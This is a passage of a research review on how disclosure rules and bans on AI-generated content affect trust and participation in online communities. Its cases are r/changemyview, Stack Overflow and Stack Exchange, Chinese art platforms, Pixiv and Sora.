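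Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues classified 4,458 individual rules from the 2024 data and found that about 18% required disclosure, 55% banned AI content outright, and 24% banned it with exceptions. More than half of the rules concerned images or art. Only about 7% mentioned text specifically, although many others covered all types of content.

Comparing trust in communities with and without a disclosure rule would be misleading, because moderators often write a rule after something has gone wrong, and members may distrust one another because of that earlier conflict. Communities for social support were less likely to have AI rules, perhaps because their members already agreed about AI. Researchers would do better to compare similar communities that chose different rules, as Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues propose. Their public data contain about 800 disclosure rules, which should be enough to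 start.

### Hidden AI comments on r/changemyview

Both r/changemyview moderators interviewed in 2023 were relatively unconcerned about AI. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in the community to test whether a model could change people's minds. The community's rules already prohibited undisclosed AI text. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the moderators only afterwards, and the moderators told the members in April 2025.

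Until then the rule had failed without anyone noticing. According to the researchers' draft paper, no member had suggested that AI might have written the comments. Members had also given many of the comments a "delta", the community's award for changing someone's mind. A lack of accusations can therefore mean that people trust a site more than they should.

The discovery angered many people. The moderators complained to the university, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The following month Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the site would do more to check that accounts belonged to people.

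The reaction on r/changemyview fits Schilke and Reimann's finding that trust falls most when someone else reveals hidden AI use. But the case was extreme, because members also objected that the researchers had experimented on them without consent and had invented traumatic experiences. An ordinary member caught posting an essay by Claude would probably cause much less anger. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether people left the subreddit afterwards or accused one another more often.

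### Stack Overflow's ban and its moderators' strike

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written by ChatGPT in December 2022, days after the chatbot's release. TechCabal's *Developers seem to be ditching StackOverflow since ChatGPT launch, stats show* quotes the site's explanation that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". So many people were posting these answers that the volunteers who check quality were under pressure.

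The ban later damaged trust between those volunteers and the company. In May 2023 the company told moderators to stop removing most posts just because they looked AI-generated. It argued that detectors were unreliable and that moderators were suspending people who had written their own answers. Moderators feared that wrong answers would pile up, and many went on strike in June. The strike ended in August, after the two sides agreed on what evidence would justify a removal. Moderators who enforce a disclosure rule need the same kind of agreement, because they have to decide who has failed to disclose.

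*Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit community for similar questions. After Stack Overflow banned AI-generated content, its answers became longer and received more upvotes than those on Reddit. But people posted fewer questions and answers there, and fewer newcomers contributed. An experiment with 440 people in the same study suggests that contributors do more to show their knowledge when they can't use AI.

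The ban probably didn't cause all of the decline, because programmers could now ask ChatGPT instead. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) estimates that ChatGPT reduced posting on Stack Overflow by about 16%, with the reduction reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023. Research cited by Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues found a similar decline across programming sites in the same network, but none in comparable Reddit communities. Posting on Stack Overflow could therefore have fallen relative to Reddit even without the ban.

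### Bans across the Stack Exchange network

Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of nearly 180 communities on subjects from physics to cooking. Many of these communities made their own decisions about AI. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 that had banned AI text by April 2023 with 85 similar ones that hadn't. ChatGPT became available to all of them at the same time, so this is a fairer test than comparing Stack Overflow with Reddit.

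The bans seem to have reduced AI text but not eliminated it. Before the bans, a detector flagged about the same share of answers as AI-written in communities that later adopted one and in those that didn't. That share then fell sharply in the communities with a ban and rose slightly in the others.

Communities received about 13% more questions after a ban. The number of answers per question didn't change, but good answers took longer to arrive. The share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 17%. Both effects came from communities on non-technical subjects such as art, culture and everyday life, where questions rose by more than a fifth. Communities on science and technology showed no significant change. When Ma and colleagues used a method designed for bans that start on different dates, they found no significant effect across all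 communities, but the effects in non-technical communities remained.

The extra questions may be a sign of trust. In non-technical communities, questions also became longer and more subjective, as if people expected a person to read them. Ma and colleagues' figures give little support to their argument that a ban attracts questions where members value social contact. Questions rose by about 11% in the more social communities and about 14% in the less social ones. Only the first result was statistically significant, because the second estimate was much less precise. The clearest difference was that questions increased where ChatGPT's answers were unreliable and barely changed where they were good, so people may have wanted correct answers more than social contact.

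These results apply only partly to disclosure rules. Both bans and disclosure rules imply that a person wrote any unlabelled post, so both could reassure members. But a ban is also meant to remove AI answers, while a disclosure rule allows them with a label. The slower answers are therefore probably specific to bans, since members who may post labelled AI answers can still help quickly. The data also end in April 2023, when models were much less reliable than they are now.

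### Two art platforms that took opposite sides

Runshan Fu, Anindya Ghose and Hongxian Huang of New York University studied two Chinese art platforms in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*. On 22 February 2023 Graffiti Kingdom, a site for illustrators, banned AI artwork. On 6 March Lofter, a broader creative community, launched a tool that generated profile pictures from written prompts. Artists protested, and Lofter took the tool offline two days later.

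Artists' habits change the longer they use a platform, so the researchers compared people at the same stage of membership. For example, if an artist had been on Lofter for exactly a year when the tool appeared, they compared her uploads in her 13th to 15th months with uploads from the same months of membership by artists who had joined three to seven months before her. Those earlier artists had completed these months before the tool existed. The main analysis covers about 140,000 creators on Lofter and 24,000 on Graffiti Kingdom.

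The table shows the estimated effect on the share of creators who uploaded anything in a month, in percentage points, and on the number of works they uploaded.

| Month after the policy | Lofter: active creators | Lofter: works | Graffiti Kingdom: active creators | Graffiti Kingdom: works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2.8 points | −23% | +1.6 points | +19% |
| Second | −6.5 points | −45% | +1.4 points | +13%, not significant |
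| Third | −6.6 points | −44% | +0.9 points | −7%, not significant |

Activity on Lofter clearly fell, but the size of the drop depends on the method. *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), the Marketing Science Institute's summary of the research, puts it at more than 15%. Uploads were still lower after six months, although the tool had been offline for nearly all of that time. The increase on Graffiti Kingdom was smaller and may have been brief. It faded after about two months according to the summary, but lasted at least six in a later analysis by the researchers.

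On Lofter, popular artists and those who also used other platforms cut back the most. Only 7% of the complaints Fu and colleagues analysed were about how the tool worked. The rest concerned broader fears about being replaced, poor quality and copyright. The researchers conclude that artists were responding to what each policy implied about their future on the platform.

The study therefore tests the effect of a platform's stance towards AI, not of disclosure alone. It also concerns pictures and measures whether artists kept uploading, not whether anyone trusted what they saw. Artists might welcome a disclosure rule as protection for human work or resent it as permission to post AI work. After the protests, Lofter promised to identify AI content more reliably and stop people from presenting it as original. Uploads stayed low anyway, but it isn't clear how much of the plan Lofter carried out.

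Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrations and comics, has something closer to a real disclosure rule. Since October 2022 it has had uploaders mark AI works, and users can filter them out. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* finds that illustrators who didn't adopt AI still uploaded less after an AI image generator launched. Their posts received fewer bookmarks, and the decline was larger among those who drew characters popular in AI images. The losses might have been worse without the labels, but the study measures the effect of AI's arrival, not that of the labels.

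### Do labels reassure members or make them suspicious?

Supporters of disclosure rules hope that labels will restore confidence in unlabelled posts, because members who can see which posts came from a model have less reason to doubt the others. Critics fear that labels will make members more suspicious of one another, by reminding them that AI is in use and that anyone who posts without a label could be hiding it.

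The best evidence that AI rules reassure members is the rise in questions after the Stack Exchange bans and the smaller rise in uploads on Graffiti Kingdom. In the Instagram experiment, labels on some AI images also made people slightly more likely to believe the unlabelled ones. But reassurance helps members only if it is justified. If many AI posts go unlabelled, members who take a missing label as a sign of human writing will trust too many posts, and may feel cheated when they find out.

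Plenty of evidence shows that people have become suspicious, but much less shows that labels are the cause. Reddit's moderators saw accusations of AI use where AI text was merely possible. Members of the Reddit community that judges whether media are real became more likely to mistake real items for AI, but this was because suspicion was growing in general. Substack's launch of scans started a public quarrel, although many complaints were about the detector's accuracy or about readers checking writers at all.

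Suspicion can also spread from posts to the people who comment on them. Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, examined 254 comments on Sora, OpenAI's platform for AI-generated videos. Viewers know that the videos are AI-made, yet some doubted that the other commenters were human. "I'm convinced all of these comments are bots," one wrote. Shen and colleagues chose heavily discussed videos and didn't measure how common such doubts were. Still, the comments suggest that labelling every post would not end suspicion if members also wondered whether the commenters were human. To address this, a forum would have to apply its rule to comments too, where detectors are least reliable.

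The evidence for reassurance is somewhat stronger because it shows large numbers of people changing their behavior, but they did so after bans, not disclosure rules. A disclosure rule seems most likely to raise trust where members come for other people's experience and opinions, and where they have good reason to think most AI posts get labelled. Moderators can limit the harm from suspicion by having members report doubts privately and by talking to the author first, as the moderators of r/changemyview did.

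No study appears to isolate the effect of a disclosure rule on trust in a text community. The EA Forum's switch from author statements to automatic labels can't isolate it on its own, because the switch affected every member at once and left no comparison group. Reddit could run a much better test by finding communities whose moderators want a disclosure rule, starting the rule in each on a randomly chosen date, and surveying members before and after. It could also count departures, reports to moderators and accusations in the comments, and compare these counts with those from communities where the rule hasn't started yet.
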